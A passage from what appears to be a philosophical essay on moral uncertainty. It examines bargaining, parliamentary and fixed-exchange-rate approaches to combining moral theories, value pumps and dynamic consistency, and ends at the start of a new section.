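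Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this preference violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. They don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms. But suppose the coin selects the first charity and the donor has not yet sent the money. Her menu, credences and fallback are the same as before, so the rule again favours a toss. The same will happen after every toss, so she will never donate.

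If each toss uses up 1 per cent of the remaining budget, the rule still requires her to toss again, because a toss for the other 99 per cent has a positive product and giving to either charity has a product of zero. After 69 tosses, half the money is gone. Tossing once and accepting the result would have been better on both theories, so this is a value pump that needs only one menu and no change of mind.

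The first toss already gave each theory a fair chance, which is a good reason not to toss again. But a rule based only on the current options doesn't take past tosses into account, so the donor has to remember the toss and treat it as binding.

She could avoid the problem by dividing the money, if the charities accept smaller gifts. When value is proportional to money, the Nash rule is indifferent between an even split and a coin toss for the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. The two options also differ in practice, because once the donor has sent both halves, she has no money left to toss a coin for.

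Another response is to keep the bargaining but remove the lottery. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with a small minority. In fact, the agent takes the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord observe that real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't.

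Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a similar version of their own theory. In one of their cases, an agent can push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. The agent has credence 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. A lottery would give a one in ten chance of pushing him. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In their alternative, the agent takes the option the lottery would most likely select, and so does not push.

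Either version stops the repeated tossing, except perhaps when there is a tie. But when there are only two options and the theories have nothing to trade, choosing the most probable winner is the same as taking a vote weighted by credence. An agent that does this can go round the voting circle described earlier and follow plans that are worse on every theory. Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament can produce such circles, and call this a major theoretical defect.

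### Trades that span several decisions

Newberry and Ord's delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Their main example is Kira, who is choosing dinner.

| Theory | Delegates | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
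| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

The 40 human-welfare delegates, who favour the pork pie, are the largest group, but they have only a little of Kira's pleasure at stake, and the other 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie. The ten delegates for all animals also strongly oppose the clams, while nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. The human-welfare delegates might reasonably want something in return, but a parliament that meets only to decide on dinner may have nothing to give them.

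According to Newberry and Ord, if the parliament considers one narrow decision at a time, its delegates can't concede something minor now in exchange for something important later, so the agent can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. Meeting once to settle every decision in the agent's life would avoid this problem, but no one could work out the result. They suggest convening the parliament for decisions where this seems intuitively appropriate. Delegates can then trade across any motions on the same agenda. In Jenny's case, they can reach the compromise worth 9 and 9 if she puts both of her choices on one agenda, but not if she holds two meetings. Some trained agents use a related method that gives each theory a limited number of votes to use across many decisions.

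Plant allows bargains to extend into the future. In his version of the dinner problem, the agent chooses between a salad and factory-farmed meat, and would enjoy the meat more. The agent has credence 0.4 in a theory on which eating the meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 in a utilitarian theory on which, Plant supposes, either meal is permissible. Plant imagines that each theory has a representative with a claim to a share of the agent's present and future time and money. The representatives might agree that the agent will eat the salad now and do more charity work later. The utilitarian representative could insist on the meat, but the other would then refuse to cooperate when its share was needed. Plant compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be rational even though it is not in a single round.

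However, imaginary representatives cannot retaliate by withdrawing cooperation if the agent eats the salad and forgets about the charity work. The agent has to keep track of the agreed trades itself, and it needs a reason to honour them.

Lloyd gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and lets representatives sign contracts about later choices. In one example, an agent with credence 0.5 in each of two theories has 100 units of money to spend now on goods D and E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E and F. Theory 1 values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1. Theory 2 values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10.

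| | First 100 units | Second 100 units | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each representative spends its own half | 50 D, 50 E | 50 E, 50 F | 750 | 750 |
| With a contract | 100 D | 100 F | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Theory 2's representative gives up its half of the first payment, where it has little to gain, in exchange for theory 1's half of the second. The contract determines what the agent should do later. Someone who faced only the second choice, with the same credences, should buy 50 units of E and 50 of F, but the agent in the example should buy 100 of F because of the first choice, even though that choice is now past. Lloyd's rule is designed to violate separability in this way so that it keeps the gains from trade.

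Under Lloyd's rule, the agent should buy 100 units of F even if it broke the contract the first time. If it first bought 50 units each of D and E and then followed the rule, theory 1 would end up with 700, less than it would have had without a contract. Lloyd replies that the agent can be reproached for its earlier mistake, so theory 1's representative in a sense got what it bargained for, which was control over what was appropriate. That may be enough for a theory of appropriate action, but it doesn't restore the lost value.

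The rule is also hard to apply, because to decide what to do now, the agent has to model every choice situation it has faced and the contracts that would have covered them. Lloyd replies that rival theories are complicated too, and that a simpler procedure could approximate the right answer.

Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory has the same starting shares but uses the Nash solution to choose among contracts. The fallback is what would happen if each representative used its own share independently. For choices that the agent can't divide, each representative instead holds a lottery ticket. In the earlier case of the flooded mineshafts, a coin toss between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries has an expected value of 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to block neither, whichever ticket wins. A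 contract can cover several decisions if the agent can decide on them together. Decisionism determines which decisions belong in one bargain, but it doesn't ensure that the agent keeps the bargain the next day, when its options have changed.

### Money divided by year

Some philanthropists already divide their resources among moral views. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, calls its approach worldview diversification. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a simple form in which a funder gives each cause the same amount every year. He assumes that Open Philanthropy does something more sophisticated.

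Call the causes green and red. Suppose that this year the last green grant funded achieves 10 units of green results, and the same money would have achieved 2 units of red results. The last red grant achieves 3 red units, and the same money would have achieved 5 green units. The funder's choices imply that a green unit is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 red units. The next year, red has better opportunities and green has worse ones. The last green grant now achieves 2 green units, and the same money would have achieved 4 red units, so the funder's choices imply that a green unit is worth at least 2 red units.

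The funder does worse on both views because of the inconsistency, as we can see by moving one grant's worth of money between the causes each year.

| | Transfer | Change in green results | Change in red results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Red to green | +5 | −3 |
| Second year | Green to red | −2 | +4 |
| Total | | +3 | +1 |

This is the same problem as Jenny's, with two years in place of two choices. As in her case, the improvement doesn't depend on how green results compare with red ones. Sempere raises the same objection to a proposal to choose which theory to follow at random, with probabilities proportional to one's credence in each.

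The transfer amounts to a loan. The red budget could gain on its own by saving its money for a year, since the same sum would then achieve 4 units instead of 3. The green budget needs money early and can get it only by borrowing from another budget. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its capital into separate buckets, each with its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save. That would allow saving but not necessarily lending. The foundation also found intuitive appeal in a principle that would let it give up a modest, ordinary amount of good on one worldview for a huge, unusual amount on another. Sempere finds this inelegant and thinks explicit relative values would work better.

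He considers two other repairs. The funder could allow trades between the budgets, or could have a fixed exchange rate negotiated between them once and use it every year. He worries that a negotiated rate would depend on arbitrary things such as bargaining skill and stubbornness, and suspects that a funder would do better to ask itself directly how much it values each kind of result. Estimating such values across causes is difficult, but he thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small amount for a foundation with tens of billions. That money would pay for research, though, which may not settle a disagreement between moral theories.

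### When credences change after a deal

Suppose the green budget borrows from the red one in the first year, and the funder then loses confidence in the view behind the green budget and shrinks it. If the funder insists on full repayment, the green budget loses money twice, first to the cut and then to the repayment. If the funder instead loses confidence in the view behind the red budget, it may see no reason to repay a cause it no longer believes in.

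In the simplest systems, a change in credence affects only future decisions. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it at the time. The shares in Plant's scheme and in the Moral Marketplace also follow the agent's credences, but that rule doesn't determine what the agent should do about promises it made under its old credences.

Lloyd argues that, at each choice, the agent should work out which contracts the representatives would have signed if the agent had always had its present credences and evidence. He does not want the "dead hand" of past beliefs to govern the agent. If the agent has largely given up a theory, that theory's old contracts should lose most of their force.

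This seems reasonable when the agent has found good arguments against a theory, but it removes much of the security that made trade worthwhile. In the example with goods D, E and F, suppose the agent spends the first 100 units on D and then loses all credence in theory 2, so it spends the second payment on E. By theory 2's measure, the result is worth 300. If theory 2's representative had refused the contract and spent its half of the first payment on E, the result would have been worth 350.

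Lloyd applies the same rule to ordinary evidence, where it looks harder to defend. In another of his examples, the agent again has credence 0.5 in each theory and 100 units to spend now on G and H, but only a 20 per cent chance of receiving another 100 later to spend on I and J. Theory 1 gives each unit of J a score of −16, so its representative badly wants to limit spending on J if the money arrives. Theory 1's representative therefore agrees to buy H, which theory 2 favours, now, and in return theory 2's representative promises to spend part of its later share on I.

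Lloyd holds that if the money does arrive, the agent should replace this contract with the one the representatives would have signed if they had known from the start that the money was coming.

| If the second payment arrives, the agent buys | Expected value at the start, theory 1 | Expected value at the start, theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 I and 50 J (no contract) | 0 | 100 |
| 75.21 I and 24.79 J (original contract) | 35.71 | 114.71 |
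| 55.04 I and 44.96 J (recalculated contract) | −32.86 | 142.94 |

The first row assumes that each representative also spends its own half of the first payment, while the other two rows assume that the agent spends the whole first payment on H. The contract in effect insures theory 1 against a 20 per cent risk. If the risk materialises, the agent recalculates the terms as if everyone had known this in advance, which sharply reduces the payout. Judged from the start, a contract that the agent will recalculate in this way is worth less to theory 1 than no contract.

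The recalculation is also dynamically inconsistent. The original contract specified what to do if the money arrived, so the agent abandons its plan despite learning nothing that the plan did not allow for. Lloyd considers it inappropriate for theory 1 to benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance, but theory 1's representative gave something up in exchange for that benefit while the outcome was still uncertain.

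Lloyd stipulates that the representatives expect future contracts to be rigorously enforced, since otherwise they wouldn't sign them. Newberry and Ord's delegates similarly believe in a lottery that never takes place. Such false beliefs are acceptable within the metaphors, but the agent then makes trades on terms it won't honor. It could avoid this by bargaining over plans that specify what happens after each possible change in its credences, and keeping to the agreed plan. Under such a plan, a theory that later loses credence could still be owed something, if that had been agreed.

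### Reasons to avoid moral evidence

If a theory's share of resources depends on the agent's credence in it, its representative may oppose any inquiry that could lower that credence. Plant describes a philanthropist with credence 0.4 in theory A and 0.6 in theory B, who suspects that studying more moral philosophy would leave her at 0.5 in each. A's representative would gain a quarter more resources, and B's would lose a sixth. (Plant's text reverses these figures.) Plant is unsure what would happen next. B's representative might overrule the proposal to study, or A's might spend its share of the philanthropist's time studying while B's spent its share on other things.

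Plant's version of the case is slightly odd, because an ideally rational agent can't expect further evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. It would already have adjusted its credence to match. If study might raise its credence in B to 0.7, study must be about as likely to lower it to 0.5. But real people sometimes predict that a persuasive book will change their minds, and B's representative would then have a reason to oppose reading it.

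Lloyd replies that each representative is certain its own theory is true, and so expects good evidence to support it. He imagines an infallible oracle that charges w units to reveal the true theory. Afterwards the agent will have 100 units of money to spend on X, Y and Z. A unit of each is worth 10, 9 and −10 respectively on theory 1, and −10, 9 and 10 on theory 2. Without the oracle, the two representatives will agree to buy only Y, for a value of 900 on both theories. With it, each expects to control all the money and get 1,000 − w. Both therefore favour consulting the oracle if it costs less than 100, which is also the most that an agent maximising expected choiceworthiness would pay.

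The reply also applies to weaker evidence. In Gustafsson's example with e = 0.1, news moves the agent's credences from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. If theory 1 is true, the news favours it with probability 0.6, so its expected share afterwards is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The same is true of theory 2 if theory 2 is true. Each representative therefore expects to gain slightly from the news, although their shares must still add up to 1.

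But a larger expected share is not always worth more. Suppose each theory favours a clinic that costs exactly half the budget, and places little value on anything else the money could buy. With equal shares, the agent will build both clinics. After the news, one representative will have 60 per cent of the budget and the other 40 per cent, which is too little for a clinic. Unless the representative with 40 per cent can obtain the rest, the probability that theory 1's clinic opens, given that theory 1 is true, falls from 1 to 0.6. The same is true for theory 2. Both representatives would therefore pay to keep the agent from learning the news, even though each is certain that its own theory is true.

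An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate has no such reason to avoid free evidence, because it can still act as it would have without the evidence. The two representatives could get the same protection by agreeing in advance to keep equal shares whatever the news is. But under Lloyd's rule, the agent would recalculate that agreement from its new credences, which would remove the protection.

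## Does one fixed exchange rate between theories solve the problem?

Bargains between theories don't last, because the agent has reason to make new ones whenever its options or credences change. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness at a fixed exchange rate has no bargain to renegotiate. In the examples so far, this agent has kept to its plans and avoided dominated ones, and a short proof shows why.

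### Why a fixed rate keeps plans consistent

Suppose the agent has converted every theory's scores into common units. It will learn something, e, and then choose. For each theory i, let pᵢ be the agent's present credence in the theory and P(e | i) the probability of learning e if the theory is true. Let vᵢ(π, e) be the expected choiceworthiness, on that theory, of what policy π prescribes after e. The value of the policy is then

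Σᵢ pᵢ Σₑ P(e | i) vᵢ(π, e),

where Σᵢ is a sum over the theories and Σₑ a sum over everything the agent might learn. Now pᵢ P(e | i) = P(e) P(i | e), because both are the probability that theory i is true and the agent learns e. Substituting this and grouping the terms by what the agent learns gives

Σₑ P(e) [ Σᵢ P(i | e) vᵢ(π, e) ].

Each bracket is the expected choiceworthiness of the prescribed option, calculated with the credences the agent will have after learning e. The option prescribed after one piece of news affects only the bracket for that news, so the best policy makes each bracket as large as possible. An agent that forgot its plan and maximised afresh when the news arrived would make the same choices. If there are several choices in a row, the argument applies to the last one first, then to each earlier one in turn.

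The agent also satisfies separability, because a bracket contains nothing about options on other branches. It satisfies plan dominance too, because if every theory gave some other policy a higher expected value, that policy would have a higher weighted sum and the agent would have chosen it.

The proof works for any exchange rate. In Gustafsson's first case, where a new argument moves the agent's credences to 0.6 and 0.4, the rate determines which of three plans the agent follows.

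| Value of one theory 1 unit in theory 2 units | Choice if the news favours theory 1 | Choice if the news favours theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Down | Up |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Down | Down |
| Above 2 | Up | Down |

No fixed exchange rate makes the agent go Up in both events, a plan that both theories rank below always going Down. Range normalisation produces that plan only because it resets the rate for each menu, to 3 in the first event and 1/3 in the second.

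### A single reward function

For an artificial agent, a fixed rate can reduce several moral theories to one. Suppose a designer gives each theory its own reward for every action in every state, and multiplies each reward by the agent's credence in the theory and by the exchange rate. The sum of the results is an ordinary reward function, R. The agent can then plan with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state s in terms of the states that may follow it:

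V(s) = the highest value, over the available actions a, of R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

The discount factor γ sets how much value one step later counts relative to value now. The equation lets the agent choose one action at a time without comparing whole policies, because the value of the next state is already calculated from the best choices from there on.

This simplification requires more assumptions than the proof. The proof requires numerical scores, theories that value risky plans by their expected value, and an agent that updates its credences by conditionalisation. It allows a theory to score a whole course of events in any way. To use a single reward function, the designer also needs each theory's value to be a sum of rewards from separate steps. A theory whose score depends on whether good and bad years are evenly spread over a life doesn't meet this requirement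 unless the state records the earlier years. If the agent may learn which theory is correct, the state must also include its current credences, because R depends on them.

The theories must also share a discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that one ordinary reward function can combine the theories when they share one, but generally not otherwise. Pitis starts from axioms instead of assuming a weighted sum. One axiom formalizes dynamic consistency by requiring the agent to rank the possible continuations of an action the same way before and after taking it.

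### Harsanyi's theorem

The weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns a society in which each person's ranking of risky prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. If the society's overall ranking also obeys these axioms and respects unanimous verdicts, it must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. As Pitis points out, the weights cannot depend on the state or the policy.

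Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, puts moral theories in the place of people. The argument covers axiologies, which are theories about which outcomes are better, and it uses four axioms:

- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.
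- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Suppose each theory's ranking satisfies these axioms, and so does the agent's own ranking, which accounts for its uncertainty. Suppose also that the agent's ranking satisfies a Pareto condition, which requires that prospects equally good on every theory rank equally, and that a prospect at least as good on every theory and better on one rank higher. Then the agent must rank prospects by a credence-weighted sum of the theories' values, at some fixed set of exchange rates. The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. According to *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (2025), Philippe Mongin pointed out in 1995 that Harsanyi's result fails when beliefs differ.

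Riedener uses the theorem to rule out many rival rules at once. My Favourite Theory violates the Pareto condition when two prospects are equally good on the favourite theory but not on another. The agent could use the second theory to break such ties, but the resulting rule would violate Continuity, since no gain on the second theory could make up for even a tiny chance of a loss on the first.

Another rival is aversion to moral risk. Suppose the agent has equal credence in two theories and adds the square roots of their values, which gives extra weight to whichever theory has the lower value.

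| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Credence-weighted sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 31 | 2.8 |
| y | 30 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Toss a coin between x and y | 15 | 15.5 | 3.9 |

The agent ranks the toss above both of its possible results, which violates Independence. If it applied its rule again after the toss, it would want to toss again, like the donor who used the Nash rule and never gave her money away.

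### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem shows that an agent who satisfies the axioms has some set of weights, but not which weights it should have. In the original choice between Up and Down, for example, an agent can satisfy every axiom whichever option it prefers. Preferring Up commits it to an exchange rate above 2, and preferring Down commits it to one below 2.

Gustafsson objects that choosing between these sets of judgements is just as arbitrary as choosing an exchange rate. He also reports a complaint by MacAskill and others that we must already have ranked the options under moral uncertainty before the argument can give us a rule, when the rule was supposed to tell us how to rank them.

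Riedener accepts the direction of the argument and treats it as a definition. On this view, a difference in value on one theory is twice as large as a difference on another if it counts for twice as much, at equal credence, in ranking prospects under uncertainty. We can find at least some comparisons by considering extreme cases. Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence in a theory that counts the welfare of all animals and 1 per cent in a theory that counts only human welfare. Surely she should not condemn a million other mammals to long lives of agony to spare one person a hangnail. If so, sparing the person a hangnail is worth less on the human-only theory than 99 times the value of sparing the million mammals on the all-animal theory.

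This limit is extremely weak, and Riedener offers it only as evidence that some comparisons hold. To narrow down which ones, Riedener appeals to general norms of belief, such as preferring simpler sets of beliefs and not changing one's mind more than new evidence requires. Suppose someone has always thought that only pleasure is valuable, and then meets an argument that beauty is valuable too. The smallest revision is to add some credence in the value of beauty and leave the value of pleasure unchanged. A given pleasure should therefore be worth the same on both theories, rather than, say, 113.27 times as much on one of them.

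Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) also derives comparisons between theories from what they have in common, but treats those comparisons as grounded in the theories' own content. Riedener doubts that there are such facts about how theories compare. If only pleasure is in fact valuable, it is unclear what could determine how valuable it would have been had beauty mattered too. The two approaches still agree about pleasure and beauty. Both work best when theories overlap in this way, and help less with pairs such as total and average utilitarianism.

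### Amplified theories

Perhaps moral theories are all about the same quantity, as rival estimates of a mountain's height are, in which case the exchange rate between them would not be arbitrary. Gustafsson grants this for the sake of argument but argues that the arbitrariness returns in the agent's credences. If there is a universal scale, two versions of utilitarianism can agree about every choice even though everything matters ten times as much on the second, which Gustafsson calls an amplified variant of the first. The usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favour either version, so the agent has no basis for dividing its credence between them.

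The original and amplified versions of a theory always recommend the same actions, but how the agent divides its credence between them can change what it does. In the choice between Up and Down, suppose the agent's 0.6 credence in theory 1 consists of 0.5 in the original version and 0.1 in a version amplified tenfold. Going Up gains 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 on theory 1 and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on theory 2, so the agent goes Up. If it moves 0.05 of its credence from the amplified version to the original, the gain falls to 0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.05, and the agent goes Down.

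One reply is that amplified variants are not really different theories. Jacob Ross suggested that they differ over how strongly we should feel, for instance how disappointed we should be about a bad outcome. Riedener imagines two people who agree about the relative importance of everything, though one feels all of it more intensely. Neither seems mistaken about value, since one is simply more emotional. If that is right, we no longer have to divide credence between amplified variants, but we also lose the universal scale that was supposed to supply the exchange rate.

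Whether or not amplified variants exist, they don't threaten consistency. If no argument can favour one version over another, nothing the agent learns will change how it divides its credence between them. In the first division above, theory 1 is amplified 2.5 times on average, and that average will stay the same however much the agent's total credence in theory 1 changes, so it works as a fixed exchange rate.

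### When one theory has much higher stakes

A fixed rate can give one theory control of almost every decision, but this isn't always a fault. In an example from Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?*, Alice has credence 0.49 in a theory on which only pleasure matters and 0.49 in one on which beauty matters too. The first rates option A 1 unit better than option B, and the second rates B 100 units better than A. Her remaining 0.02 is in a theory that only ranks the options, and it ranks A higher. A would win a vote by 0.51 to 0.49, but Tarsney thinks Alice should clearly choose B. That seems right, because the two main theories value pleasure equally, so the 100 units represent a real difference in what is at stake.

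If total utilitarianism outweighed average utilitarianism by 100 to 1, we would have less reason to accept the result, since it might come entirely from the choice of exchange rate. Amplified versions of a theory can make the imbalance unlimited. Suppose an agent has credence 1/4 in a version amplified 2 times, 1/8 in a version amplified 4 times, 1/16 in a version amplified 8 times, and so on. Each version adds the same amount to the theory's weight, so the total is infinite and outweighs every ordinary theory.

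An agent can be perfectly consistent even if one theory determines all its choices. The agent could choose an exchange rate that prevents this, for example by equalising the theories' variance over a very broad set of options, as long as it keeps that rate when its available options change. It would still have to justify using that set of options.

Gustafsson argues that even arbitrary rates are worth accepting because, if held constant, they usefully constrain the agent's choices. In his example, a constant rate rules out one of four plans, and the choice among the other three depends on the rate. This benefit may seem modest, but rules without an explicit rate don't avoid the arbitrariness either. If an agent can randomise between plans, then any plan that no other plan or lottery beats on every theory is best for some fixed set of weights, though some weights may be zero. An agent that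 avoids dominated plans therefore acts as if it had exchange rates, at least within a single decision tree. For instance, Jenny's joint bargain matched what she would have done at any rate between 1/19 and 19.

### Theories that do not supply numbers

The consistency proof multiplies choiceworthiness by probability, which makes no sense for theories that only rank options. Tarsney describes other theories that only sort options into permissible and impermissible, such as an extreme libertarianism consisting only of prohibitions. Some theories allow infinite value, and some have two kinds of value, where the second only breaks ties in the first.

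An agent can stay consistent over time even if one of its theories has a strict order of priority. Suppose that, under one theory, an agent should minimise the probability of breaking an absolute prohibition, and consider welfare only when that probability is equal. The agent can keep two totals for each policy, one for the prohibition and one for everything else, and compare the second only when the first is tied. The regrouping in the proof works for each total separately, so the agent will still want to follow its plan when the news arrives. But the agent must then make every choice that affects the first total on the basis of the prohibition, even if its credence in the theory is one in a million. Such theories also violate Continuity, so Riedener's theorem doesn't cover them.

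Theories that only rank options are harder to include. Tarsney considers three approaches. The agent can add structure to them, for instance by turning ranks into Borda scores. It can ignore the extra structure of the other theories and take a vote. Or it can combine similar theories first, then combine the results.

Tarsney objects that voting can make a series of choices worse according to every theory. Suppose the agent has equal credence in three theories and faces three choices, and each theory values the series by adding up the values of its parts.

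| Choice | Option that wins the vote (theories 1, 2, 3) | Other option (theories 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Total | 2, 2, 2 | 10, 10, 10 |

No fixed exchange rates would lead the agent to choose the first option every time. That would require each theory's weight to be at most a tenth of the other two combined, which cannot be true of all three at once.

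Adding structure avoids this loss if the numbers stay the same from one choice to the next. Tarsney objects that the agent has to invent these numbers, since infinitely many sets of them fit any ranking. Tarsney therefore tentatively prefers to combine theories in stages, and illustrates the method with Betty, who sees a truck with failed brakes heading for five trapped people. She can save them only by destroying the truck, which would kill its innocent driver, Carl, and destroy the priceless art he is carrying.

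| Theory | Credence | Kill Carl | Don't kill Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters | 0.3 | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty matter | 0.3 | −230 | −100 |
| Killing innocent threats is required here | 0.25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Killing innocent threats is forbidden | 0.15 | impermissible | permissible |

A simple vote favours killing Carl by 0.55 to 0.45. But if Betty first combines the two numerical theories, killing him scores −78 and not killing him scores −60. The pair then votes as a bloc against killing, and not killing wins by 0.75 to 0.25. This uses the information about the stakes without inventing numbers for the other two theories.

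### Does combining theories in stages preserve consistency?

The first stage preserves consistency if Betty's exchange rate is fixed, but the final vote can still make her choices inconsistent. Tarsney discusses a case from MacAskill in which theory 1 only ranks the options, while theories 2 and 3 share a scale.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | first | second | third |
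| 2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Theories 2 and 3 together favour C and have 5/9 of the agent's credence, so C wins the vote. If the agent then rules out theory 2, its credences become 4/7 in theory 1 and 3/7 in theory 3, so A wins. Evidence against a theory that ranks A first has therefore made the agent choose A.

The same reversal can make the agent abandon a plan. Suppose it will learn whether theory 2 is true before it chooses. Its best plan is to choose A if theory 2 is true and C if theory 2 is false, because this plan is worth 20 on both theories 2 and 3, which together have most of its credence. But if the agent learns that theory 2 is false, the new vote favours A. An agent that foresaw this would pay a small fee to bind itself to the plan. As long as the fee is also a loss on theory 1, paying it is worse on every theory than following the same plan for free.

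A fixed exchange rate is safe if the numerical theories will keep more than half of the agent's credence whatever the agent learns. Their combined verdict then always wins the vote, and the original proof applies to them. The other theories have no influence in this case.

Tarsney replies that nearly every approach has the defect in MacAskill's case, including variance normalisation once the agent is also uncertain about the facts. An agent that adds structure could avoid the defect only by comparing all theories without statistical methods, and Tarsney finds it implausible that such comparisons have a natural basis. But consistency doesn't require a natural basis. If the agent scores theory 1's ranking as 20, 10 and 0, it plans to choose A whatever it learns, and does so. If it uses 2, 1 and 0 instead, it plans to choose C unless theory 2 is true, and does that too. Theory 1 gives no basis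 for preferring either set of numbers, yet they lead to different choices whenever theory 2 is false.

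## When must the theories' weights change over time?

A fixed exchange rate between theories keeps an agent consistent only if the agent always measures each theory's value from the same date. If two theories discount the future at different rates, an agent that measures value from the current day, using the same weights each time, can abandon its plans even though its credences and options stay the same.

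Pitis illustrates this with procrastination. Each day, an agent either works or plays, and we can treat its two aims as two theories. On the play theory, a day of play is worth 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.5, so tomorrow counts half as much as today. On the work theory, a day of work is worth 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Neither theory gives any value to the other activity, and the agent adds the two theories' values with equal weight.

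| Plan | Play theory | Work theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it slightly prefers to work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It does the same every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

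Looking ahead doesn't help. If there is a last day, the agent will play on it whatever it did before. On the day before that, it therefore only has to compare 0.5 with 0.3, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An agent that expected to play forever would give up as much as 2.2 units on the first day for a device that forced it to work from the next day on, although it could carry out the same plan without giving up anything.

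The proof that a fixed exchange rate keeps plans consistent still holds if the agent scores whole policies from the first day. The procrastinator instead measures value from the current day. Measured from the first day, a unit of play on the second day is worth 0.5 and a unit of work is worth 0.9. If the agent counts them equally on the second day, it therefore changes the exchange rate, even though its weights seem unchanged.

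### Why one set of weights is not enough

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose each theory ranks policies consistently, but the theories may have any discount factors. Then no combined ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- Expected utility: the combined ranking is complete and transitive, and satisfies Independence and Continuity.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers one continuation to another before taking an action if and only if it prefers it afterwards.
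- Pareto indifference: if every theory is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
- Two technical conditions: the method works for any set of theories, and every theory can sometimes affect the result.

The theorem also needs at least three policies, none of which is a lottery between the other two.

The proof compares two ways of continuing after an action. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in value between them on theories 1 and 2, measured after the action. Measured before it, the differences are γ₁Δ₁ and γ₂Δ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent weights the theories by some w₁ and w₂, so its own difference before the action is

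w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.

Dynamic consistency requires this to equal the difference after the action multiplied by a discount factor γ for the agent as a whole, which is

γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

If theory 2 ranks two continuations equally and theory 1 does not, then Δ₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁. If instead only theory 1 ranks the two equally, γ must equal γ₂. For the procrastinator, the same γ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

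One way to avoid the conflict is to require all theories to use the same discount factor. Pitis notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have often assumed this without justification when combining tasks. Pitis also asks whether there is an objectively correct discount rate, which would remove the conflict. But if discounting is part of a moral theory's position on the future, changing its discount rate turns it into a different theory.

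Another way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to let the weights change, since the proof assumes that they are the same before and after the action. Pitis shows that the agent can meet all the conditions if it multiplies each theory's weight by that theory's discount factor at every step.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Weighted value of playing | Weighted value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
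| 1 | 1 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | **0.27** |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.13 | **0.24** |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.06 | **0.22** |

The agent plays once and then works every day, as it planned. To do this, it needs to track only one extra number for each theory, the running product of that theory's discount factors. Remembering its whole history would require a number of states that grows exponentially with time. If the discount factors never vary, the agent only needs to know how much time has passed, but Pitis also allows them to depend on the situation and the action.

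### Could the theories share a compromise rate?

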